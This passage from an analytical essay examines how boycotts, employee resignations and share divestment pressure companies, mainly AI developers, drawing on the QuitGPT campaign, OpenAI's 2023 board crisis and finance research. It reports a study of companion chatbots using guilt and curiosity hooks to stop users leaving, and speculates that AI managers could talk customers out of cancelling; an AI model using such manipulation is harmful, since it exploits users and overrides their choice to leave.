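Altman said that the contract contained the same core limits that Anthropic had asked for. Many users saw the contract as opportunistic, since he had supported Anthropic's position shortly before. "Cancel ChatGPT" spread on social media, and some users posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. An online campaign called QuitGPT collected pledges to leave. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), the campaign also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund that supports Trump.

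The figures that circulated afterwards came from the app-tracking firms Sensor Tower and Appfigures, and from the campaign. They measure different things over different periods. The main reports are TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) and The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

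| Figure | Who counted | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT up 295% | Sensor Tower | 28 February against the day before | TechSpot |
| New installs of ChatGPT down 13%, then a further 5% | Sensor Tower | 28 February and 1 March | IBTimes UK |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT up 775% | Sensor Tower | 28 February against the day before | IBTimes UK |
| Claude's daily US downloads above ChatGPT's for the first time | Appfigures | 28 February | The Daily Star |
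| 1.5 million pledges to leave | QuitGPT | By 5 March | IBTimes UK |
| 700,000 pledges to leave | QuitGPT | By mid-June | Everything-PR |
| ChatGPT at 1 billion monthly app users, up 62% | Sensor Tower | June against a year earlier | TechSpot |
| Claude's monthly users up 640% | Sensor Tower | June against a year earlier | TechSpot |

The 295% rise means about four times as many Americans deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. None of these reports gives a figure for how many people deleted the app. IBTimes UK compares the rise with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent", presumably meaning the usual change from one day to the next, because an app that lost 9% of its users every day would soon have few left. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

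Claude's rise wasn't all due to the boycott. It ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and it had stayed in the top ten since. The boycott probably accounts for its final move to first place. Claude's US downloads had already risen 37% on the Friday, so some people may have come because they admired Anthropic's refusal rather than because they objected to OpenAI's contract.

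The campaign's own numbers are the least reliable. A running total can't fall from 1.5 million in March to 700,000 in June, so either the two figures count different things or one is wrong. Nobody outside the campaign has checked how many of the people who pledged actually left. Even 1.5 million would have been less than 0.2% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

The boycott didn't stop ChatGPT's growth, and by June it had passed 1 billion monthly app users. It might have grown faster without the boycott, and the worldwide total could have risen even if use in the United States fell. AdNews' *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?* (2026), an opinion piece from July, refers to a drop in paid subscriptions. But in April, two months after the boycott began, card data showed that 2.4% of the American consumers whom Egan and colleagues tracked were paying OpenAI, while 0.5% were paying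 Anthropic. Claude's growth lasted, but it started from a much smaller base, and Nordqvist links the rapid growth in payments to Anthropic with the release of a new model.

OpenAI revised the contract within days, and Altman promised more safeguards against surveillance of Americans. He also said any use by intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. OpenAI kept the contract, and TechSpot said the new terms left "several obvious loopholes".

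The change came too soon for lost revenue to have caused it, since most subscribers pay by the month. OpenAI was more likely responding to the criticism and to the losses it expected if the criticism continued. It could have learned little from the uninstalls alone, but customers explained their objections in one-star reviews and public posts. They used exit and voice together, and neither would probably have worked as quickly alone.

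It is also unclear how much OpenAI stood to lose. A subscriber on its $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year. If all 1.5 million people had been subscribers and had stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $360 million, well over the contract's maximum value. If only one in twenty had been subscribers, it would have lost $18 million. When a user who pays nothing leaves, OpenAI saves the cost of answering her questions but loses the chance to show her adverts or sell her a plan later. OpenAI may also have been thinking of its investors. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found the campaign still active in June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public.

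One case of exit in the same dispute failed. The Pentagon, a far more powerful customer than any subscriber, threatened to leave Anthropic and then did, but Anthropic didn't give way. Its refusal won it admirers among consumers. When customers want opposite things from a company, losing some of them can attract others. The government's six-month deadline also shows how much harder it is for a large organisation to switch than for an individual.

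People who moved to Claude got a supplier that had refused two particular uses, not all military work. By June there were reports that the National Security Agency was using an Anthropic model for offensive hacking. Someone who objected to all military use of AI would not have found a better option among the largest developers.

This example is hard to apply to an AI-run company because so much depended on a chief executive who reacted to public anger. An AI manager whose goal was subscription revenue might hardly have noticed the boycott. If a company already loses 6% or more of its subscribers each month, a few extra cancellations don't stand out unless a person or system asks customers why they left. An AI manager that did notice might find a cheaper remedy than changing a contract, such as talking customers out of leaving.

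### Products that try to keep people from going

Some AI products already do something like this on a small scale. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and their users often say goodbye before logging off. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond. A language model played the user in 200 short conversations with each app, ending each one by saying it was leaving.

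In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some that the chatbot would suffer, and some that the user would miss something interesting. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and has no premium features to sell, gave no manipulative replies. Companion chatbots can therefore avoid manipulation, but the audit can't show whether the other companies designed it or their models picked it up in training.

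De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. After a neutral reply, they stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The largest increase they reported across all measures and tactics was 14-fold. Some participants stayed out of curiosity and others to protest, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving.

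In a last experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving such a reply and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give up the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply and 74 after one in which the chatbot seized the user's arm. After the hint about one more thing, the tactic that had delayed people longest, it was 43, which is not statistically different from the neutral reply. If real customers react in the same way, exit will discourage clumsy manipulation but not the effective kind.

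These experiments measured the end of a single conversation, and the longest average delay was about a minute and a half. Cancelling a paid account is a different decision, and companion apps lose many customers over time despite their farewell messages. The companies are also run by people rather than AI. But an AI system whose goal was to reduce cancellations could try thousands of messages and keep the ones that worked, which on this evidence would be the ones customers don't resent.

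### When software does the buying

Customers can use AI too. A buying agent could compare suppliers every month, fill in the forms and transfer the data, which would cut the switching cost in the earlier example from 60 to almost nothing. The supplier would then lose the customer if it fell even slightly behind its rivals. Whether this happens depends on what influences the agent's choices.

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a market with one online platform, six sellers and an AI agent that shops for consumers. The platform decided the order of the products, and the sellers wrote the descriptions and could pay for a better position. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error what earned them most. The agent strongly preferred products near the top of the list, a preference Affonso based on tests of real models. In one test, Claude Sonnet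 4 picked from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

The platform learned to favour sellers who paid, and the sellers learned to write descriptions that swayed the agent. Consumers' benefit, measured as product quality minus price, was 37.1% lower than in a market where products were ranked by quality and described honestly. Affonso then let consumers override half of the agent's recommendations, which reduced the loss to 15.1%. About two-fifths of the harm remained, even though consumers were checking the agent far more often than most people would.

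The platform's ranking made more difference. When the platform ranked by quality alone, the sellers' attempts to sway the agent left consumers 9.6% better off, because the better sellers had more money to spend on their descriptions. When Affonso fixed the weight given to payments, the sellers' tactics harmed consumers only if the ranking depended entirely on payment. This suggests that people would gain more from choosing a platform with honest rankings than from checking individual purchases.

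The simulated consumers couldn't switch platforms because there was only one. The simulation therefore shows how badly things can go when nobody can leave, and competition between platforms might limit the damage. The results also depend on the agent's biases. When the agent judged only quality and price, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together almost vanished. Newer AI models may be closer to judging this way, though a platform would still have a reason to look for any remaining biases.

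The first condition for exit is that customers notice a poor deal, and they are less likely to notice when an AI agent shops for them. Someone who never sees the alternatives doesn't know she could have done better, so she has no reason to leave the platform or the agent. It also matters who supplies the agent. Amazon runs the shopping assistant Rufus, which 250 million customers have used, but Amazon also ranks the products and sells many of them. An independent agent that a customer pays for and can replace has less reason to favour one shop, although its developer might still accept payments from sellers.

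An agent that looks only for quality and price will also ignore a company's conduct. But a customer could tell it once to avoid companies that sell surveillance tools, and it would apply the rule to every later purchase. A boycott would then last with almost no effort, whereas QuitGPT had to keep reminding people for months. If millions of customers relied on the same agent, a change to its default settings could move them all away from a supplier at once, perhaps before the supplier could change its conduct. The agent's developer would then make the decision, and that developer could be one of the companies customers wanted to leave.

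## Employees leaving, and how a threat to leave supports protest

Employees often find out what a company is doing before its customers do, and the company can't operate without at least some of them. They can object, quit, or threaten to quit, and much of Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is about how these responses affect one another. Almost all the recent evidence on employees, like that on customers, comes from AI developers.

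### How leaving weakens protest, and how it can help

Like the groundnut shippers, the employees who care most about a problem may leave first and take their complaints with them. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees care a great deal about safety and each raise ten objections a year. The other 80 raise one each, for a total of 280. If a rival with a better reputation hires 15 of the 20, the company loses 15% of its staff, but objections fall by more than half, to 130. Replacing them with 15 people who each object once a year raises the total only to 145. The new employees will probably be less critical than the people they replace, because people who strongly dislike the company's conduct are less likely to apply.

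Managers can safely ignore employees who could never leave. Let *L* be what the company would lose if a group of employees left, *p* the chance that they would leave if managers refused their demand, and *C* the cost of granting it. Managers who care only about these costs give in when *p* × *L* > *C*. If ten engineers would cost $20 million to replace and there is an even chance they would leave if refused, such managers would spend up to $10 million to meet their demand.

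A threat to leave can support a protest without anyone quitting. Quitting mostly ends that leverage, because the company has then lost the employee and can't avoid the loss by giving in. A resignation can still have an effect if it draws publicity or leads managers to expect that others may follow.

Hirschman concluded that voice works best when people can leave, but not so easily that they go at the first disappointment. Loyalty helps by keeping them there long enough for managers to hear an objection and act on it. It also makes a threat to leave more informative, because managers can't assume that someone who plainly wants to stay was leaving anyway.

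At work, though, loyalty can also keep people quiet, because managers may treat a critic as disloyal. According to a study reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety because they fear reputational damage. The figure may not describe staff at the leading developers, because "AI workers" can include far more people.

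Exit can also prompt voice. In 1989 so many East Germans left their country that people who wanted to stay protested for change, and Hirschman later accepted that exit had prompted voice there. The departures probably showed those who remained how many others were unhappy. Employees need to know how many of their colleagues are unhappy before they can make a collective threat. Unions traditionally organise such threats. The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff found in the 1980s that unions also reduced resignations by giving workers another way to get changes. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees and no recognised union, so its staff have relied on open letters.

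### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI had clear legal authority over its chief executive, Sam Altman. They ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and they didn't answer to investors. Under the bylaws, a majority of them could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman with a few minutes' notice. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications".

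The dismissal itself began with voice, when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, raised concerns about Altman's conduct, including his handling of safety. According to a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, Sutskever and others compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and documents at the board's request.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a leading researcher, Jakub Pachocki, resigned the same day. By Saturday the directors had agreed in principle to step down and take Altman back, but they missed the deadline. On Sunday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated talks at OpenAI's offices. The directors instead gave Altman's job to Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees announced that they were leaving.

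On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman, Brockman and several researchers to start a new AI team. That day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them unless the board stepped down. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too and apologised publicly. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again.

Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. It concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

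The employees defeated the board by making Altman's dismissal too damaging to the company to uphold. Nobody overruled the board or challenged its right to dismiss him. In the terms above, *L* was almost the entire workforce of a company whose value lay largely in what its researchers knew. Microsoft's offer raised *p* because it let the employees change jobs together instead of looking for work one by one.

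Each signature also made the next one safer. By the time 700 people had signed, anyone who refused risked being left at a company with hardly any colleagues. The 97% signing rate therefore probably overstates how many employees wanted Altman back. Helen Toner, who lost her board seat, said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

A board with a public mission might in principle have let the company fall apart if it thought that safer than Altman's return. But the researchers would have carried on at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders, so letting them go would have ended the non-profit's control over their work without stopping it.

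The employees' threat to leave clearly benefited Altman and the investors who had pressed for his return, including Microsoft and Thrive Capital. Many employees also had money at stake, because Thrive was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he came back. Employees may also have sincerely believed that the board had made a bad decision and explained it poorly, and the letter alone isn't enough to tell that motive from the financial one.

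The non-profit existed to benefit humanity, but only the directors represented the public in the talks, and most of them lost their seats. Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the directors were right about Altman, because the investigators' findings never appeared in a written report. The employees' threat to leave would have worked equally well for a good or a bad cause, since its force came from what the company would lose if they left.

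### What quitting and speaking out can cost

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The company's terms allowed it to cancel even the vested shares of those who refused.

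An engineer who held $3 million in vested shares and $2 million in unvested ones would lose the unvested shares if she left quietly. Under the old terms, she could also lose the vested shares if she left and criticised the company. If she stayed and complained, she would lose nothing at first, but she would lose the unvested shares if her managers dismissed her for it.

The unvested shares therefore discourage exit and make voice inside the company riskier, while a non-disparagement agreement stops people from criticizing the company after they leave. A rival that wants the engineer can compensate her for the shares she loses, but nobody is likely to pay her for publishing a criticism. A dissatisfied employee therefore loses less money by joining another AI developer than by leaving the industry and explaining why.

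Owning shares also affects when employees are willing to threaten to leave. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had a financial reason to act together, because reinstating Altman protected the value of their shares. The same shares would discourage them from supporting a campaign to cancel a profitable product.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms. One former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the cancellation provision, but critics disputed this. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision and began releasing former employees from their promises.

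Companies may still make departing staff sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested shares. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary, warned of this, though the warning might refer to OpenAI's old terms. The commentary drew on *New York Magazine* interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Resignations and open letters, 2024 to 2026

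OpenAI's retreat over its exit terms is one of the clearest cases of staff changing an AI developer's policy. The demand was specific, the company gave up little by meeting it, and refusing would have made recruitment harder.

Resignations over the direction of a company have usually achieved less. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to new products. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then broke up their team and moved its members elsewhere in the company, so the departures probably left safety researchers with less influence there. In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Some AI workers gained legal protection for reporting catastrophic risks in 2025, but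 through a California law rather than a concession by the companies.

In February 2026, several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week and warned publicly about the risks (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Neither company is known to have changed its policy in response. The resignations posed little threat because the researchers had already left and few colleagues had promised to follow.

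Some of the former employees in the *New York Magazine* interviews had tried voice before leaving. According to 不懂经, staff complained that their leaders listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them. The interviewees knew when they joined that AI could be dangerous, and some joined for that reason, but they lost trust in the people in charge. Some former staff have since kept trying to influence the industry through public campaigning or outside auditing.

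Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 had a larger effect. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on making AI more capable, had moved there from OpenAI four months earlier. In a widely shared post, he said he was leaving because AI could cause human extinction. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written a few hours earlier that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's case differed from earlier resignations because important employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

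The departure seems to have strengthened protest, as departures did in East Germany in 1989, rather than simply removing a critic. One person left, and others who could still threaten to quit spoke up. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the following days the heads of leading AI companies called for development to slow down. Releases continued nonetheless. The same issue covered OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and concerns that it was harder to monitor for misbehaviour.

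They faced other pressure besides Coxon's resignation. In July about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed a letter to the US government (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). They wanted the government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7 San Francisco, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). More people signed than at OpenAI in 2023, but they worked for many employers and addressed the government, so none of the companies faced losing nearly all its staff if it refused.

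Staff seem to have had more success influencing OpenAI's political activities. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

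An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that the company valued internal debate but based its policy positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies also said that executives were reacting to safety incidents and a political backlash, and hoped to shape rules they now thought inevitable. The employees' account is plausible, but they had reason to exaggerate their part, and OpenAI had reason to play it down. Because so many pressures favored the same change, nobody can say how much the staff contributed.

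Apart from Altman's return, the successful demands were modest. Giving up a donation or supporting a bill costs an AI developer much less than delaying a model, so *C* was low. No public threat from employees has yet made a leading developer stop building more capable AI. The thousand signatories in July may have asked the government for a slowdown partly because no single company could slow down without falling behind its rivals.

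### When AI does the work

Automation could weaken an employee's threat to leave in two ways. If AI can do her job, the company loses less when she goes, so *L* falls. If other employers need fewer people too, she has fewer places to go and managers will doubt that she means it, so *p* falls as well.

Workers also put pressure on companies by choosing not to join them. A company with a bad reputation may have to pay more or accept weaker applicants. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a socially harmful industry could instead use competent AI workers. They also expect people and companies to invest less in human skills as soon as automation looks likely. In the short run, that might help workers who already have those skills, because fewer people would be training to replace them.

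AI developers are the best place to look for early signs. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because an AI system can write every line of a change while an engineer decides what the change should do, notices that it does something else, and sends it back.

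If all those engineers had walked out that month, only about 12% of the changes could have gone ahead as before. So a collective threat on the scale of the one in November 2023 would still have been powerful. But the figure comes from one company, and "steer or contribute" could mean anything from a week's work to a quick approval.

The share of code changes that require an engineer doesn't show how many engineers a company needs. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week and 880 of them require an engineer. If each engineer can handle 10 a week, the company needs 88 engineers. If better AI lets each of them handle 44, it needs only 20, although 88% of the changes still require an engineer. The company could then lose more than three-quarters of its engineers without slowing down, and most of them would have no leverage left.

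The remaining 20 might have more power than before. Each would be responsible for over four times as much work, and 20 people can agree on a demand more easily than 88. This is the best reason to doubt that automation will simply take power away from staff, and there is already some evidence for it at AI developers. Curi describes a small number of researchers so hard to replace that the most sought-after were offered hundreds of millions of dollars. They have favourable vesting schedules, which make leaving cheaper, and wide freedom to criticise their industry in public. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people.

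A company can buy off a few powerful employees, or dismiss them without stopping the business, but neither works against a whole workforce. Paying 20 people $10 million each costs $200 million, while paying all 4,500 of OpenAI's staff the same would cost $45 billion. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, alleging that they had mishandled sensitive information. Curi saw the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent. If the allegation was true, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them, but other employees may still have become more cautious.

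A small elite also can't be relied on to represent anyone else. In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI used a subcontractor's workers in Nairobi, some of whom earned less than $2 an hour, to label disturbing material for ChatGPT. The workers alleged lasting psychological harm and complained about pay and working conditions. Highly paid researchers have little personal reason to threaten to leave over such complaints. Some of the people who moderated content for ChatGPT and other products formed a union in 2023, but labellers are much easier to replace than a chief scientist.

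The researchers' leverage may be temporary. Coxon told *New York Magazine* that he feared the research process would escape human direction, according to 不懂经. People still supply ideas and direct the AI systems. Once AI can do that too, the company will lose little when its best researchers leave. Researchers who want to use their influence to make AI development safer probably have to do so before they finish the work that would make them replaceable.

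When AI already runs a company, the indispensable people may work elsewhere. Luna, an AI agent, manages a shop in San Francisco. The shop needs a clerk on site, but it could replace him fairly quickly, so he would have little influence over it by threatening to leave. The shop also depends on the Anthropic researchers who build the model Luna runs on. If they threatened to leave Anthropic unless it restricted some use of the model, they could affect thousands of businesses that had never employed them.

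Automation could also strengthen a board. If AI had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023, the threat by 745 employees to leave would have put much less pressure on the directors, who might well have kept Altman out. Whether that would have been better depends on how good their reasons were. The directors would also have needed the AI systems to keep working for Altman's successor, which would have depended on whoever controlled those systems.

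## Whether selling shares disciplines a company or only changes its owners

Selling shares, unlike quitting a job, takes nothing directly from the company, because every share sold has a buyer. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. They closed at $88.91 on 20 November, but Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that trades between investors did not change the amount Anthropic had raised. A fall to $60 would not have changed that amount either.

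If selling disciplines a company, it has to do so through the share price. The argument has three premises:

1. Sales lower the price.
2. A lower price hurts the people who make the company's decisions, through their pay, the cost of new capital or the risk of a takeover.
3. Those people respond by changing the conduct that the sellers objected to.

Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary companies, and much of it concerns pollution, which researchers can measure more easily than most other harms.

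### How far selling moves the price

Sales can lower a share's price even if investors learn nothing new about the company from them, because other investors have to take on the risk that the sellers gave up. Suppose a share will pay 100 on average next year. Ignoring interest, investors require a discount of 5 because the payment is uncertain, so the price is 95. Now a fifth of investors refuse to hold the shares. The others each have to hold a quarter more than before, so they require a discount a quarter larger, or 6.25, and the price falls to 93.75.

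If the company stopped the conduct at issue and the objectors came back, the price would return to 95. Reform would be worth 1.25 a share, so shareholders would gain only if it cost less than that. In general, if the original discount is *d* and a fraction *q* of investors refuse to hold the shares, the price falls by *dq* / (1 − *q*).

| Investors who refuse | Discount | Price | Most that reform can cost per share |
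|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.56 | 94.44 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 93.75 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| 80% | 25 | 75 | 20 |

The effect grows faster than the number of objectors, so small campaigns achieve very little. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) built a fuller model of the same mechanism in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*. With realistic numbers in the model, more than 20% of investors had to shun polluters before any polluter found it worthwhile to reform. The paper cited evidence that green investors held at most 10% of funds at the time.

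Even this may be too optimistic, because investors hold shares in many companies. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) derived a formula in which the change in a company's cost of capital depends on how much money belongs to investors who shun certain companies, how much of the market those companies make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest. The last factor matters most. If oil shares and other shares rise and fall almost together, an investor can swap some of the others for oil shares with hardly any added risk, and so needs hardly any discount to do it.

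Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investing accounts for under 2% of US stock market wealth, and that the companies it shuns make up about a quarter of all companies. At those figures, divestment raises the shunned companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A company raising $1 billion would pay an extra $44,000 a year. They calculated that socially conscious investors would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

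They also looked at what happened when companies entered or left the index behind the largest social index fund because their social ratings had changed. Share prices barely moved. That fits the formula, but only a little money follows the index, so this tests small sales and can't show what would happen if half the market sold.

From the 1970s, campaigners against apartheid pressed universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that operated in South Africa. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined share prices around the announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and corporate withdrawals. They found little discernible effect on the companies or on South African markets. One reason was that most of these companies did only a small part of their business in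 South Africa, so whether they stayed or left mattered little to investors. The campaign may still have helped to turn opinion against apartheid, which a study of share prices can't detect.

Other studies have found larger effects. In *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk*, Luo and Balvers (2015) found that shares that some institutions refuse to hold earn a substantial extra return, which is consistent with the remaining holders requiring a discount. *When Does a Stock Boycott Work?* studied the campaign to make investors sell their shares in companies that did business in Sudan. Where the campaign was more intense, fewer investors held the shares and prices were more depressed. The companies' own reports also suggested that some had changed their policies in Sudan. But campaigners probably concentrated on the companies most involved in Sudan, which was at war, and those companies'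 shares might have done badly anyway.

Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate is for large, varied groups of companies, which makes the shares easy to replace. But a very successful AI-run company could account for several per cent of the whole stock market. If some investors sold its shares, the remaining holders could not spread the extra risk so thinly, and the price might fall by closer to the amounts in the table.

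### Pay and takeovers

When the share price falls from 95 to 93.75, a chief executive with $500 million in shares loses about $6.6 million. One with $5 million in shares loses about $66,000, which is unlikely to change their strategy.

In *Exit or Voice?*, Saint-Jean (2025) used data on 1,995 American mutual funds and 1,910 companies to test whether such personal losses matter. Saint-Jean classed a fund as an "exit fund" if, other things equal, it invested more in companies with better social ratings, so that a scandal might lead it to sell. Because well-behaved companies attract such funds, simply comparing companies with and without them would be misleading. Saint-Jean therefore looked at times when a fund's own investors withdrew large sums, forcing it to sell shares for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. After a forced sale, the fund had fewer shares it could threaten to sell.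 If the threat had been restraining managers, misconduct should have increased.

Saint-Jean measured misconduct by news reports of recent wrongdoing, such as discrimination or fraud, and found that losing exit funds had no effect on it on average. It did have an effect at companies where the chief executive's wealth depended heavily on the share price. But even among the quarter of companies where it depended most, the effect was smaller than that of losing funds that voted against management on social questions.

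Paying managers in shares seems to make them notice a threat to sell, but it doesn't make reform more profitable. If reform costs 2 a share and would bring back only 1.25, a chief executive with a large shareholding loses more by reforming than one with a small shareholding. Share-based pay gives managers the same interests as shareholders, including an interest in letting the company do harm when harm is profitable.

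A takeover threatens managers' jobs as well as their wealth. Suppose a company would be worth 95 a share under competent managers but trades at 80 because the present ones waste money. A bidder can buy a majority at 88, replace the managers and gain 7 a share. This gives managers a reason to keep the price up, and shareholders who sell make a bid more likely by pushing the price down.

The threat of a takeover works against waste because the bidder profits by ending the waste. When the share price is low because a fifth of investors disapprove of the company, a bidder profits by reforming it only if reform costs less than 1.25 a share. If reform costs more, a bidder who doesn't mind the harm can buy the company and carry on as before. Such a bidder could also take the company off the stock exchange, so that the objectors' opinion would no longer affect a share price.

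Bidders also need shareholders to make good decisions about their offers. *Weak Governance by Informed Active Shareholders* (Goldman and Wang, 2021) models a large shareholder who can influence a takeover and then trade on private information about it. The opportunity to trade can lead this shareholder to support a takeover that destroys value or oppose one that would create it. At some companies, even buying all the ordinary shares would not give a bidder control. At Anthropic, a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. According to Zinner, all the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9%.

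### What managers do about a higher cost of capital

A company may not behave better when it has to pay more for capital. Suppose a polluter is choosing between a dirty project, which earns 10 a year forever, and a clean one, which needs new equipment and earns 5 next year, with earnings growing by 5% a year after that. Earnings of *C* next year that grow at a rate *g* are worth *C* / (*r* − *g*) today, where *r* is the cost of capital. If capital costs 10%, each project is worth 100. At 12%, the dirty project is worth 83 and the clean one 71. The higher cost of capital favours the dirty project because the clean one earns more of its money later.

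Hartzmark and Shue (2026) make this argument in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*. Using data from 2002 to 2020, they sorted companies into fifths by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue. The dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the cleanest. When a dirty company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tons per $1 million of revenue over the following year, while clean companies' emissions hardly changed.

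A company's emissions and its financing costs could move together for other reasons, such as the arrival of a new chief executive, so Hartzmark and Shue also used changes in financing costs that were unrelated to any one company's pollution. In some years investors are unusually keen on dividends, which lowers the cost of capital for companies that pay them. In those years, dirty companies with high dividends cut their emissions by 43 tons more per $1 million than other dirty companies did. Dirty companies close to bankruptcy instead emitted 40 to 75 tons more.

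The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size needs careful interpretation. The dirtiest companies emitted roughly 1,300 tons per $1 million of revenue, so an extra 6.2 tons is about half of one per cent. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right that divestment has raised the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, the extra pollution comes to less than 0.03 tons, and on those estimates selling shares has done almost no harm or good.

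Hartzmark and Shue also measured emissions per dollar of revenue. A company that can't afford to grow may pollute less in total even while it pollutes more for each thing it makes. Someone who only wants the company to shrink therefore has less reason to worry about their result. None of their tests traced the effect of ethical investors selling their shares, and they say the overall effect of this kind of investing is still an open question.

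How more expensive capital would affect an AI developer depends largely on which of its spending takes longest to pay off. If that is safety research, the developer would cut it first and have more reason to release models early. If it is training much larger models, the developer would slow that down. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

Managers also need to believe that sellers will buy shares again if the company reforms. The 1.25 in the earlier example comes entirely from objectors buying again. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds kept avoiding dirty companies even after large cuts in emissions, but rewarded clean companies for cuts that were large only as percentages. In 2021 the insurer Travelers emitted about 1 ton per $1 million of revenue, and the building materials supplier Martin Marietta emitted about 1,000. Eliminating Travelers' emissions would reduce emissions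 per dollar of revenue by about as much as a 0.1% cut at Martin Marietta.

If investors go by ratings, managers can improve the rating without improving the company's conduct. Saint-Jean cites research on companies that responded to environmental scandals by selling their polluting plants to other companies in their supply chains. Their environmental scores rose even though total pollution did not fall.

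### When a large shareholder knows more than the market

Selling can be more powerful when it reveals information to other investors. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer 2009) makes the best-known case for this. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if the chief executive runs it well, and $90 if she spends its money on a pet project that is worth $500,000 to her. She owns 100,000 shares and expects to sell them soon. Most investors can't see what she is doing and will find out only after she has sold.

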